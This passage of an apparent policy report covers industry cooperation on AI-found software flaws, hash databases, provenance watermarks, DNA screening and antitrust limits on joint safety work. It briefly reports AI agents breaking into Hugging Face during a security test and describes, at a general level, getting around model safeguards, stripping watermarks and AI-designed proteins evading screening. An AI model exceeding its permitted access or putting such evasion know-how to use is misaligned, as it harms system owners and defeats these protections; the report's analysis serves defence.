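| Repair is ready | Day 29 | Day 135 |
| User installs it | Day 36 | Day 225 |

The bank finishes 84 days before an open model could catch up at the earliest. The hospital is exposed for 105 days if the lag is four months, and for 15 days if it is seven months. Finding the flaw in half the time would save the hospital only five days. Halving the 80-day wait for a reviewer would save 40 days, and halving the hospital's delay in installing the repair would save 45.

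The real head start may be shorter than this. Attackers can try to get around the safeguards of a closed model, or study the published repair from day 135 to learn where the flaw was. Defenders who get access late also have a shorter head start. The water and power companies that joined Glasswing in June were eight weeks behind the first partners, so a four-month head start would have shrunk to about two months.

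### The burden on volunteers

Many important open-source projects depend on a few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

AI has made it easy to send open-source maintainers reports of flaws, including bad reports. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, paused its reward programme for internet software in March 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that flaw reports were arriving faster than maintainers could deal with them. Some maintainers have also asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

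Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week and receives 100 reports, 20 of which describe real flaws. She needs half an hour to reject each false report and four hours to repair each real flaw. The false reports take 40 hours and the repairs take 80, so she finishes after 24 weeks. If somebody removes the false reports first, she finishes in 16 weeks. If they also send a tested repair with each remaining report that takes her an hour to review, she finishes in four weeks.

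In Patch the Planet, security engineers generally ask maintainers what they want, check each finding, remove duplicates, and write and test the repairs, but maintainers decide what to accept. OpenAI says maintainers have accepted 458 of 661 repairs, or 69%. The accepted repairs amount to 24% of all the issues found, about twice the share of Anthropic's reports that have led to a released repair. This fits the idea that ready-made repairs help, but OpenAI works with far fewer projects, and those projects agreed to take part.

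A maintainer who receives a ready-made repair still has to understand the change, because a bad repair can create a new flaw, and then look after the code for years. Grants can pay for that time, unlike model credits. The Linux Foundation's Alpha-Omega fund has paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better tools for releasing software, according to AWS. In Anthropic's original commitment, the model credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations.

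### Objections to the programmes

One objection is that staged access favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners were among the richest companies in the world, and some of them sell security products. A smaller security company without access would have had trouble competing with them. The price also favours large firms. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A scan with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750, a large expense for a volunteer though trivial for a bank.

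Starting with large firms protects many other people, because a repair to Apple's or Microsoft's software reaches more than a billion users. AI developers have also widened access since then. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that OpenAI's $1 billion gives priority to water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. These points justify the order in which people got access more than they justify letting each developer choose that order alone. Published criteria and a way to appeal would help a small company that thinks a developer has unfairly turned it down.

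Critics also say that AI developers create the danger and then sell protection from it. In a dispute over how GNOME, a group of open-source programs, handles security reports, the developer Eli Schwartz argued that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the ones putting users at risk (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*). The companies do gain commercially. A credit costs an AI developer less than its face value if the normal price includes a profit, and an organisation that gets used to a subsidised tool may later pay for it.

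Developers can reply that the flaws were there already. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that was 27 years old. They can also argue that if one company stopped, others would soon build similar models. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many would do so within 6 to 12 months. That argument is a good defence of a single company but a weaker one of the whole industry, because the leading developers together determine how quickly these abilities arrive. They should therefore pay for more of the repairs if they profit from the speed.

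Another objection is that developers can lose control of dual-use tools. An approved user could misuse the model, or a thief could steal the user's password. The model could also get out of control, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Rivals might also copy the model. Graphistry, a company that tested GLM-5.2, suggested that GLM-5.2's makers had illegally trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this. If it is true, giving more people access to closed models could help rivals catch up sooner and shorten defenders' head start.

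Tools that return only repairs reduce this risk but don't remove it. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but a criminal might copy an open-source project into his own account, scan it, and use the suggested repairs to locate flaws in other people's systems. Developers could look for customers who scan popular projects they don't maintain. Denying defenders these tools would be worse, because attackers will probably get similar models anyway and the flaws would remain.

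### Competitors with some shared work

Glasswing and Daybreak are mostly separate, competing efforts. OpenAI launched Daybreak in response to Glasswing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Each company chooses its own partners, promotes its own models and publishes its own totals. The rivalry probably increased the money on offer, but it also duplicates work. Both companies have examined cURL, for example. If each found 100 flaws in a project and 60 were the same, the maintainers would get 200 reports about 140 flaws.

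The same companies also do some work together. In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI put $12.5 million into a fund for open-source security, according to Security Point Break's *Open Source Groups Get $12.5M Security Boost* (2026). If a security engineer costs $200,000 a year, that pays for about 62 engineers for one year. The fund is much smaller than OpenAI's $1 billion, most of which can only be spent on OpenAI's own programme. But shared money can go to the project that needs it most, whichever company's model found the flaws, and agreeing on each donor's contribution makes it harder for one donor to leave the others to pay.

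Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June, comes closest to a shared queue for reports and repairs. Its founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as banks and telephone companies. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes a single response team and disclosure process, so that maintainers deal with one partner instead of a stream of conflicting reports and repairs. Some developers feared that Akrites would take over projects that were slow to make repairs. The Linux Foundation says it will act as maintainer only for important software that has no active maintainer, and that existing maintainers will otherwise stay in control.

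AI developers could use a shared queue of flaw reports to remove duplicates and put the most dangerous flaws first. The queue would also hold reports of thousands of unrepaired flaws in one place, so a break-in there would do more damage than one at a single company. Its operators could reduce this risk by keeping each project's reports separate and deleting the technical details after a flaw is repaired.

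Several projects already aim to provide a common queue. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Chainguard, one of Akrites' founders, had also started a system called Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others. The US government has Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) says will reduce duplicate scanning. If Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle don't share their lists, they could send maintainers the duplicate reports that a common queue is meant to prevent. Security practitioners also doubted that Gold Eagle would do much to speed up repairs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*.

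A shared programme could also change what AI developers compete over. Today the easiest number to advertise is how many flaws a model has found. Pat Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, wants Akrites to measure how many repairs people have installed. Companies that run hospitals, banks and power grids could report their installed repairs to Akrites without saying publicly which of their systems are still exposed. An AI developer would then get little credit for finding thousands more flaws unless it had also helped somebody install the repairs.

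## Shared tools against abusive content, fakes and dangerous biological orders

Repairing software does not help a child whose abuser posts pictures of her, or voters who see a fake video of a candidate. Internet companies have shared tools against illegal images for well over a decade, and AI developers have begun to join this effort and build similar tools of their own.

### How companies recognise known images

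Hash matching identifies known harmful files by comparing short fingerprints of them, called hashes, instead of the files themselves. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so it can also find resized or compressed copies.

The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft donated to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has never published the full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together how it probably works. A match goes through these steps:

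1. Trained staff at a child protection organisation confirm that an image shows abuse.
2. PhotoDNA turns the image grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
3. It divides the small image into 36 overlapping squares and takes four measurements of the edges in each, which gives 144 numbers between 0 and 255. These numbers are the hash.
4. The organisation adds the hash to a list and sends the list to companies.
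5. When somebody uploads a picture, the company calculates its hash and measures how far it is from each hash on the list.
6. If the distance is below a set threshold, the company treats the picture as a match. It can then remove the picture and report the user.

If two hashes differ by 10 at each of the 144 positions, the distance between them is 120, the square root of 144 × 10². Steinebach found that a threshold between 150 and 175 was a good compromise, so these two pictures would match. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

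The main users are members of the Tech Coalition, an industry group against child sexual abuse online. Of the 57 members that answered the group's survey, 37 used PhotoDNA, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Matching videos is harder because companies use incompatible types of hash. Google, Meta, NCMEC and Thorn, a child safety group, have worked on a system that lets companies check videos against NCMEC's list whichever type they use. The system has hashed more than 784,000 videos, but 13 Tech Coalition members still had no way to match videos in 2025.

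### Why new images escape

A hash list of known files can stop every copy of a picture that people upload after somebody has found and confirmed the first. It can't include a picture that nobody has seen before, so if an offender makes 1,000 pictures with an AI model and posts each one once, the list stops none of them.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps one of the main lists. It adds AI-generated images that look real, because UK law treats them like photographs. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that the charity recorded 4,586 AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded that year. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that it assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as many per month. The IWF sees only part of what exists, so these figures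 are better evidence of the trend than of the total.

Companies find new images with classifiers, AI models trained to identify what a picture shows. The number of Tech Coalition members with image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, partly because the group grew. A classifier's result is an estimate about a picture that no person has examined, so it needs more human checking than a hash match.

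AI developers can act earlier, by using hash lists to remove known abuse images from their training data and by training their models to refuse requests for new ones. They have also worked together on shared templates for reports to NCMEC. One records the prompt and the model's output. Another covers images that a company's own testers produced while looking for weaknesses, so that police don't search for a suspect or victim who doesn't exist.

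### Databases of terrorist content and suspicious accounts

Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, but countries and companies disagree about what counts as terrorist content. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database for content its members mostly agree on. A member that finds such content adds its hash and a label. Other members can search their own services for matches and decide under their own rules what to do about them.

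At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT had 33 members at the time. Seven more joined in 2025, including Anthropic, TikTok and Roblox (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). The members also warn one another during attacks. If a gunman streams a shooting, they can hash his video and look for copies before it spreads widely. GIFCT activated this warning system 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

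Through the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, companies share information about people as well as files. An offender may contact a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service. Each company sees only part of this. Through Lantern, the game company can send the others a signal, such as an account name, a web address or a description of the offender's behaviour. They then check whether the offender is also on their services and decide what to do.

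One case in the annual report began when police asked Meta about a man who was sharing abuse images. Meta investigated, reported him to NCMEC and sent signals through Lantern. Block, a payments company, then found 18 accounts it linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse images, and Microsoft found several gaming accounts. The police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests. The AI developers' own exchange has published no case this specific.

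The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* gives these figures for the year:

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Companies taking part | 31 |
| Companies that met the standard for active use | 23 |
| Signals shared | Nearly 1 million |
| Accounts acted on | 31,504 |
| Web addresses acted on | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content acted on | 17,778 |

The companies took action about 77,000 times, or roughly eight times for every 100 signals. A signal that led to no action may still have been correct, since the person it concerned may have no account with any other member. One good signal can also expose a whole network. It would help to know how many of these actions the companies later reversed.

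### Mistakes, oversight and appeals

Even a very low error rate produces many errors when a company checks enough files. If a system wrongly matches one upload in 10 million to a known abuse image, a billion uploads produce 100 wrong matches. If those uploads also include 10,000 copies of known abuse images and the system finds 98% of them, it makes 9,800 correct matches, and about 99% of its matches are right. If there are only 100 such copies, it makes 98 correct matches and 100 wrong ones, so more than half of its matches flag innocent users. A company should therefore have someone look at the picture before it reports a user to the police.

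Nobody outside the system knows PhotoDNA's real error rate. Steinebach cites NCMEC's claim of less than one false match in a trillion, but suspects that the figure rests partly on mathematical assumptions. In his larger test, he compared 600 pictures with about 160,000 others and found no false matches at the thresholds he recommends. Those 96 million comparisons are far too few to confirm a rate of one in a trillion. Different photographs from the same series were the most likely to be confused.

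A wrong entry in a shared database causes errors that better matching software cannot prevent. Suppose an employee at one company mistakes a news photograph of a bombing for propaganda and adds its hash. If 20 members each find and automatically remove 5,000 copies, 100,000 posts disappear, even though the software matched every copy correctly.

Other members could notice the mistake, but they rarely comment on one another's entries. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of the hashes in GIFCT's database had any feedback. Most of it was positive, but that reveals little about the other 98%. GIFCT can't check the entries itself because it holds no copies of the content. Privacy laws eventually require members to delete their copies too, but the hashes can stay in the database after nobody can check the originals.

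People can also disagree about the labels. Most hashes have a label for the type of behaviour in the content, and 76% of those are labelled as glorification of terrorism. The same footage has the same hash whether a post uses it to glorify an attack or to document a war crime.

When the database had only 13 participating companies, the law and policy journal *Just Security* complained that outsiders knew almost nothing about the database's contents, how often it led to wrongful removals or how many users appealed. GIFCT has since published its criteria and yearly figures on what the database contains. It also had outside researchers lead a review and promised to carry out their recommendations during 2025. Lantern is more closed. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* said that researchers, charities, police and governments could not use it.

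Mistakes in Lantern can harm people more, because companies may close their accounts. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights, pointed out that a user banned by several companies because of one bad signal has to appeal to each separately. If five companies ban an innocent woman and each has an 80% chance of correcting its mistake on appeal, she has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five accounts back, assuming the companies decide independently. She may not know that the bans are connected.

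Companies should therefore share corrections through the same channel as the original signals. A company that finds a signal was wrong could mark it as disputed, and every company that acted on the signal would have to review what it did. BSR also recommended setting up an advisory board, checking quality regularly and, once companies used Lantern more, considering outside audits.

The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarised a discussion among companies, researchers and human rights groups. Participants worried that governments would press companies to use the databases for other purposes. This would be technically easy because PhotoDNA will search for any image on the list it receives, as Steinebach notes. Participants also expected more wrongful removals for Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority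 languages, and thought that small platforms would struggle to check signals before acting. Yet one participant thought that not using these tools probably posed larger risks to human rights. That seems right for images of child abuse, where a person has confirmed each entry and almost nobody defends the content, but the case is weaker for glorification of terrorism.

### Provenance data and watermarks

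Hash lists identify harmful files that somebody has already found. AI developers can help people recognise new fakes by marking whatever their models produce.

The main standard for provenance data, the attached record of a file's origin and changes, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a user creates a picture with an AI model that follows the standard:

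1. The developer's software writes a record of which program made the picture and states that it used AI.
2. It adds a cryptographic hash of the picture, so that the record fits no other picture.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key that belongs to the developer.
4. If the user edits the picture in another program that follows the standard, that program adds its own signed record.
5. A viewer's software checks the signatures and calculates the hash again. If someone has changed the picture or the record without signing the change, the check fails.

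Anyone can run this check with free software, but few people will do it for every picture they see. So in practice, social media platforms have to check the record and show users the result.

The record is easily lost by accident. Many platforms discard attached data when they compress an upload, and a screenshot is a new file without the old record. A missing record doesn't prove that a photograph is fake, since most genuine photographs don't have one either. A valid record shows who signed it, but a camera can also sign a photograph of a staged scene.

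A watermark is part of the content itself, so it usually survives compression and screenshots better than metadata does. SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, slightly changes the pixels of an image in a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. In text, a language model often has several suitable next words, and SynthID uses a secret key to favour some of them.

As a simplified example, suppose the key favours half of all words at each step and the watermark raises their share from 50% to 60%. A 400-word article would then contain about 240 favoured words instead of 200, a difference of four standard deviations, which chance almost never produces. A 25-word message would contain about 15 instead of 12.5, a difference of only one standard deviation, so the detector could not distinguish it from text written by a person.

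Heavy editing can weaken a watermark, and rewriting a text can remove it. A detector finds only the watermarks it was built for, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Developers also have to decide who may use a detector, because forgers can test their fakes against a public one, but if only the developer has access, the public has to trust what the developer reports.

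Platforms have been slow to use either type of label. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, in a description that viewers had to open. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested several platforms the same year with 516 AI-generated posts, of which they correctly labelled about 30%.

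A label has to survive every step to reach a viewer. Suppose 80% of image generators attach a record, 80% of editing programs keep it, 30% of platforms show it and half of viewers notice. Then only 9.6% of viewers of an AI-generated picture learn what it is. That figure would rise to just 12% if every generator attached a record, but to about 26% if 80% of platforms showed it. AI developers therefore can't do much more by themselves, unless they also own a platform, as Google and Meta do. Under California's AB 853, which the governor signed in 2025, large platforms would have to show users provenance data from January 2027 and could not knowingly remove it.

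### The 2024 election accord

Companies had promised to work together on these labels before the 2025 tests. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Among other things, they agreed to develop provenance data and watermarks, look for deceptive content on their services and tell the public what they were doing.

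The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, later reviewed the accord and criticised it for lacking clear measures of progress and any independent way to check what the companies had done. The White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness.

The flood of fakes that many people had feared did not arrive. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They thought people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The accord may have helped a little, but there was no similar election year without one to compare it with. The results are also weak evidence about future elections, because AI-generated video has improved a great deal since 2024.

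### Safety tools for small companies

A large platform can build its own software to find and remove harmful content, but a small game studio may have only one person for the job. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) argued that open-source developers could build much of what small companies need, such as rules engines that automatically sort suspicious posts, screens where people review them, and systems that record each decision.

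The nonprofit Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) launched in February 2025 to develop and maintain such software. Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox were among its first backers. One of its projects, Osprey, is a rules engine that Discord built for itself. Any company can now run and adapt it without paying for a licence.

AI developers have also released classifiers with open weights. OpenAI published two called gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, after working with ROOST. A company writes its rules in ordinary language, and the model checks each message against them, so a children's game and a medical forum can use the same model with different rules about drugs. Because the model runs on the company's own computers, users' private messages don't have to go to OpenAI.

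Independent tests show why a company shouldn't rely on such a model alone. Richard Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts. The best one judged 85% of them correctly. Its accuracy was 91% on prompts from public test collections but only 34% on new ones, perhaps because its training data had included similar public examples. The prompts were addressed to chatbots, so a classifier could do better or worse on forum posts.

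Even a good classifier leaves people with many posts to review. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that finds 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 harmful posts and 999 harmless ones. At 30 seconds each, a moderator would need about nine hours to check them. For the studio with one employee, software that speeds up those reviews may help as much as a slightly better classifier.

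### Screening DNA orders

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories. A customer sends a sequence, the series of letters that describes a piece of DNA, and receives the DNA by post. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could try to order part of a dangerous virus or the instructions for making a toxin. AI models can help more people attempt this, and whether they succeed depends partly on DNA companies outside the AI industry.

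To screen an order, a supplier first checks who the customer is. Its software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and an expert examines anything that looks similar. The supplier can then ask why the customer needs the sequence, refuse the order or contact the authorities. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which several suppliers founded in 2009, have agreed to screen both customers and sequences.

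Like a hash list, this software looks for similarity to something already known. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft worked with screening companies to test, entirely on computers, whether four screening programs would recognise AI-designed versions of proteins known to be dangerous. Some programs missed many of them. The researchers privately warned the people who could fix the problem, and several makers updated their software before the study appeared. After the updates, the programs flagged an average of 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

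Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous. About 3% of those most likely to be dangerous still passed screening. But the study is a good model for joint work. An AI company had the skills to find the weakness, the screening companies could repair it, and they agreed to keep the details from the public. Researchers who want the sensitive data must apply to an independent biosecurity organisation.

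Better screening software doesn't help if a supplier doesn't use it. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, they may stop 90% of people who choose a supplier at random, but someone with a dangerous order can look for the tenth. Screening also costs money and delays some honest customers, so a supplier that skips it can offer lower prices. In 2024 the US government tried to change this by telling researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 required those rules to be revised. A funding condition like this gives suppliers a reason to screen, but it doesn't affect those that sell only to private customers or abroad.

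### One builder, many users or every supplier

The tools need different kinds of cooperation, much like the three cases of joint protection in the economic models.

| Tool | What it needs most | If one company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Open classifiers and review software | One good builder that keeps them up to date | The others lose nothing |
| Hash lists | An accurate list and wide adoption | Known files can still spread on its service |
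| Lantern | Wide adoption among services that offenders use | Investigators lose part of the trail |
| Provenance data | Wide adoption by AI developers, editing programs and platforms | The label may disappear there |
| Watermarks | Adoption by every supplier of convincing fakes | Forgers can use its model |
| DNA screening | Adoption by every supplier | Dangerous customers can order there |

Donations work best for tools that only one developer needs to build. For hash lists, free licences and compatible formats matter more than creating another list, which is why the Tech Coalition helps its members obtain PhotoDNA.

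Voluntary promises are least useful where every supplier has to take part. The companies most willing to screen DNA orders or watermark their models' output are probably the ones that criminals already avoid. A law could bind the others more easily in the DNA trade than in AI, because inspectors can visit DNA factories but can't check every computer that holds a copy of an open model. Helping honest people prove that their pictures are genuine may be more practical than expecting every forger's model to add a watermark.

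## What competition law lets rivals do together

Some safeguards work only if every supplier adopts them, so competitors might want to bind one another by contract instead of waiting for a law. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits such contracts. It allows most of the joint work that AI developers have done so far, but it probably prohibits an agreement to slow down together, which some of their leaders now want.

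### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. The section applies only to agreements. A developer can decide alone to delay a model for a year, but if it agrees with a rival that both will wait, a court can examine the agreement.

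Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm or why the companies made them. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. Suppose four developers agree to use a shared test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a fifth company sues them. The case would go through three steps:

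1. The fifth company has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example because the test wrongly fails its cheap and harmless model.
2. The four developers then have to show a benefit to competition, for example that customers get safer models and can compare them.
3. The fifth company can still win by showing that a less harmful agreement would have achieved the same benefit, perhaps one that let outsiders correct the test.

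Companies that sue often fail at the first step, so the choice between the two methods can decide a case. The law firm Holland & Knight expects this choice to be decisive for any agreement to slow AI development.

The Supreme Court limited the use of safety as a defence in its 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that could endanger the public. The Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products, but it struck down the rule because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. It held that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

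Developers can defend an agreement by arguing that it improves what customers get, but not by arguing that competition is too dangerous to allow. This is a particular problem for agreements that prevent harm to third parties. Courts recognise the benefit of a shared test that makes a model more reliable for its buyers. But if the test mainly protects hospital patients who have never used the model, the benefit falls outside the market for AI models, and courts may give it little weight.

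Good motives are no defense when the conduct is illegal per se. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing, even though better pay might have given poor defendants better lawyers.

### From joint lobbying to a joint slowdown

Under US law, asking for legislation is one of the safest things rivals can do together. In *Noerr* (1961), railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to get laws passed or enforced, even if the companies hope to harm their competitors. *Pennington* (1965) confirmed that joint lobbying of government officials is also protected. This protection, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, rests on the right to petition the government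 and on the fact that any resulting restraint comes from the government, not from a private agreement.

The doctrine does not protect sham petitions, such as baseless objections that a company files only to delay a rival's permit. It did not protect the lawyers' boycott in Washington either. Developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a six-month pause, but they could not agree to stop releasing models until Congress granted one.

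Sharing information about technical threats is also fairly safe. If one developer tells another that a certain prompt gets around its safeguards, both can still compete on price, quality and timing, and neither has to discover the problem alone. The risk depends on what else they discuss. If the developer adds that it is delaying its launch until March to fix the problem, it reveals some of its plans to a rival.

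Joint research is a little riskier. Courts weigh it under the rule of reason because researchers who combine their skills may produce something none of them could have produced alone. The legal risk becomes serious when the partners also restrict their separate research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

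Common standards can help customers compare products, but they can also exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote a widely used safety code and vote against allowing plastic pipes, which lost by 394 votes to 390. State and local governments often adopted the code as law, so the steel companies claimed they were petitioning the government. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1988 because companies with a financial interest had made the decision inside a private body. A safety standard for AI is less risky if outsiders can help write it and each developer decides separately whether to follow it.

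Anthropic's Project Glasswing raises similar concerns about exclusion because only selected organisations can take part. According to AI Central, an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket argued that this restriction could violate section 1. A per se claim seems unlikely to succeed, since the central agreement is between a supplier and the users of its product, and courts normally judge such agreements under the rule of reason. The partners would take a bigger risk if they agreed among themselves to keep a competitor out.

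Agreeing on release dates comes close to limiting output. If two developers would have released better models in March and April but agree to wait until June, customers lose months of competition. A short delay can still be legal if it is necessary for a legitimate joint project, in which case lawyers call it an ancillary restraint. For example, five developers that share a newly discovered jailbreak could agree to keep it secret for two weeks while each repairs its own model. An agreement not to launch any new models during those two weeks would be much harder to defend.

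An agreement to slow development is the riskiest kind, because restricting development is its main purpose. A limit on the computing power that each company uses to train models looks a lot like a production quota. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court would see an agreement to slow down collectively very differently from an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

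A court might still choose the rule of reason, since judges are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement without examining it. The developers' best argument would then be that customers want safe models and that a catastrophe could destroy the market they compete in. No court has tested that argument for AI. Arguing instead that racing each other is dangerous would be close to the argument that the engineers lost.

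Competition law can thus obstruct an agreement that would make society better off. In the precaution game, two developers would each gain if both spent an extra month testing, and people outside the industry could gain far more. But a contract between them to delay every release by a month might be illegal. A law requiring the same delay would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than carrying out an agreement with its rival.

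### The protections available

Companies worry about antitrust suits from customers and competitors as well as from the government, because anyone who wins damages can recover three times what they lost. Suppose 10 million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a jury finds that an illegal agreement made their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. Together they would have lost $120 million, so the damages would be $360 million, and one company in the agreement could have to pay all of it.

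The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission offered some reassurance in their 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, it covers technical information such as threat indicators and defensive measures. It does not cover prices, output or strategic plans, so it would help a developer that shares a jailbreak but not one that shares its release schedule. The statement is only guidance, although a court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

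A company that wants a more specific answer can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. In October 2014, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not plan to challenge a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter covers only the project the company described, and the department can change its mind. State governments and private plaintiffs can still sue.

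The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research stronger protection. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the two agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, which in the example above is $120 million instead of $360 million. But the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the research members do outside the venture. It would therefore help developers build a safety test together, but would not protect an agreement to use less computing power for their own models. In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

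The Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence and emergencies, lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between competitors. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against government and private antitrust suits. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic.

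This existing route comes closest to covering a joint slowdown, because a supervised agreement can go beyond sharing information. Officials would have to accept that slowing AI development served national defence, and the president would have to want the agreement. In September 2026 President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

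Congress can also create an antitrust exemption, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed one for AI in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which concerns sharing information about risks from frontier models. One supporter said in a press release that the bill would help identify risks from espionage and self-improving AI models faster (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

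PolicyRisk's *S5105* (2026) describes the Schiff-Banks exemption as an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the conduct, and the exemption would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or similar violations. This protection is weaker than that of the 2015 Act, which requires courts to dismiss such suits promptly. The exemption would also probably not cover a joint slowdown, which resembles an output limit more than a warning.

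The table compares these protections. Its last column is a judgement about each one's likely reach.

| Protection | Suit by the federal government | Private suit | Would it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Unlikely over technical sharing | Possible | No |
| Business review letter | Justice Department unlikely to sue over the project described | Possible | Only if the department approved one, which is doubtful |
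| Research and Production Act | Possible, under the rule of reason | Possible, but without triple damages | No |
| Supervised voluntary agreement | Companies have a defence | Companies have a defence | Possibly |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Attorney general could still seek an injunction | Companies have a defence if they prove good faith | Probably not |

### The dispute of 2026

Developers had less guidance than usual when the dispute began. In 2000 the two agencies had issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which described "safety zones" for some kinds of joint work they would not normally challenge. The safety zone for research required at least three independent research efforts besides the joint one. A joint effort by four of six frontier developers would not have qualified, because only two other developers would have remained.

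The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, according to AI Central. The agencies took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Anthropic had said publicly that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI developers could collaborate on safety standards.

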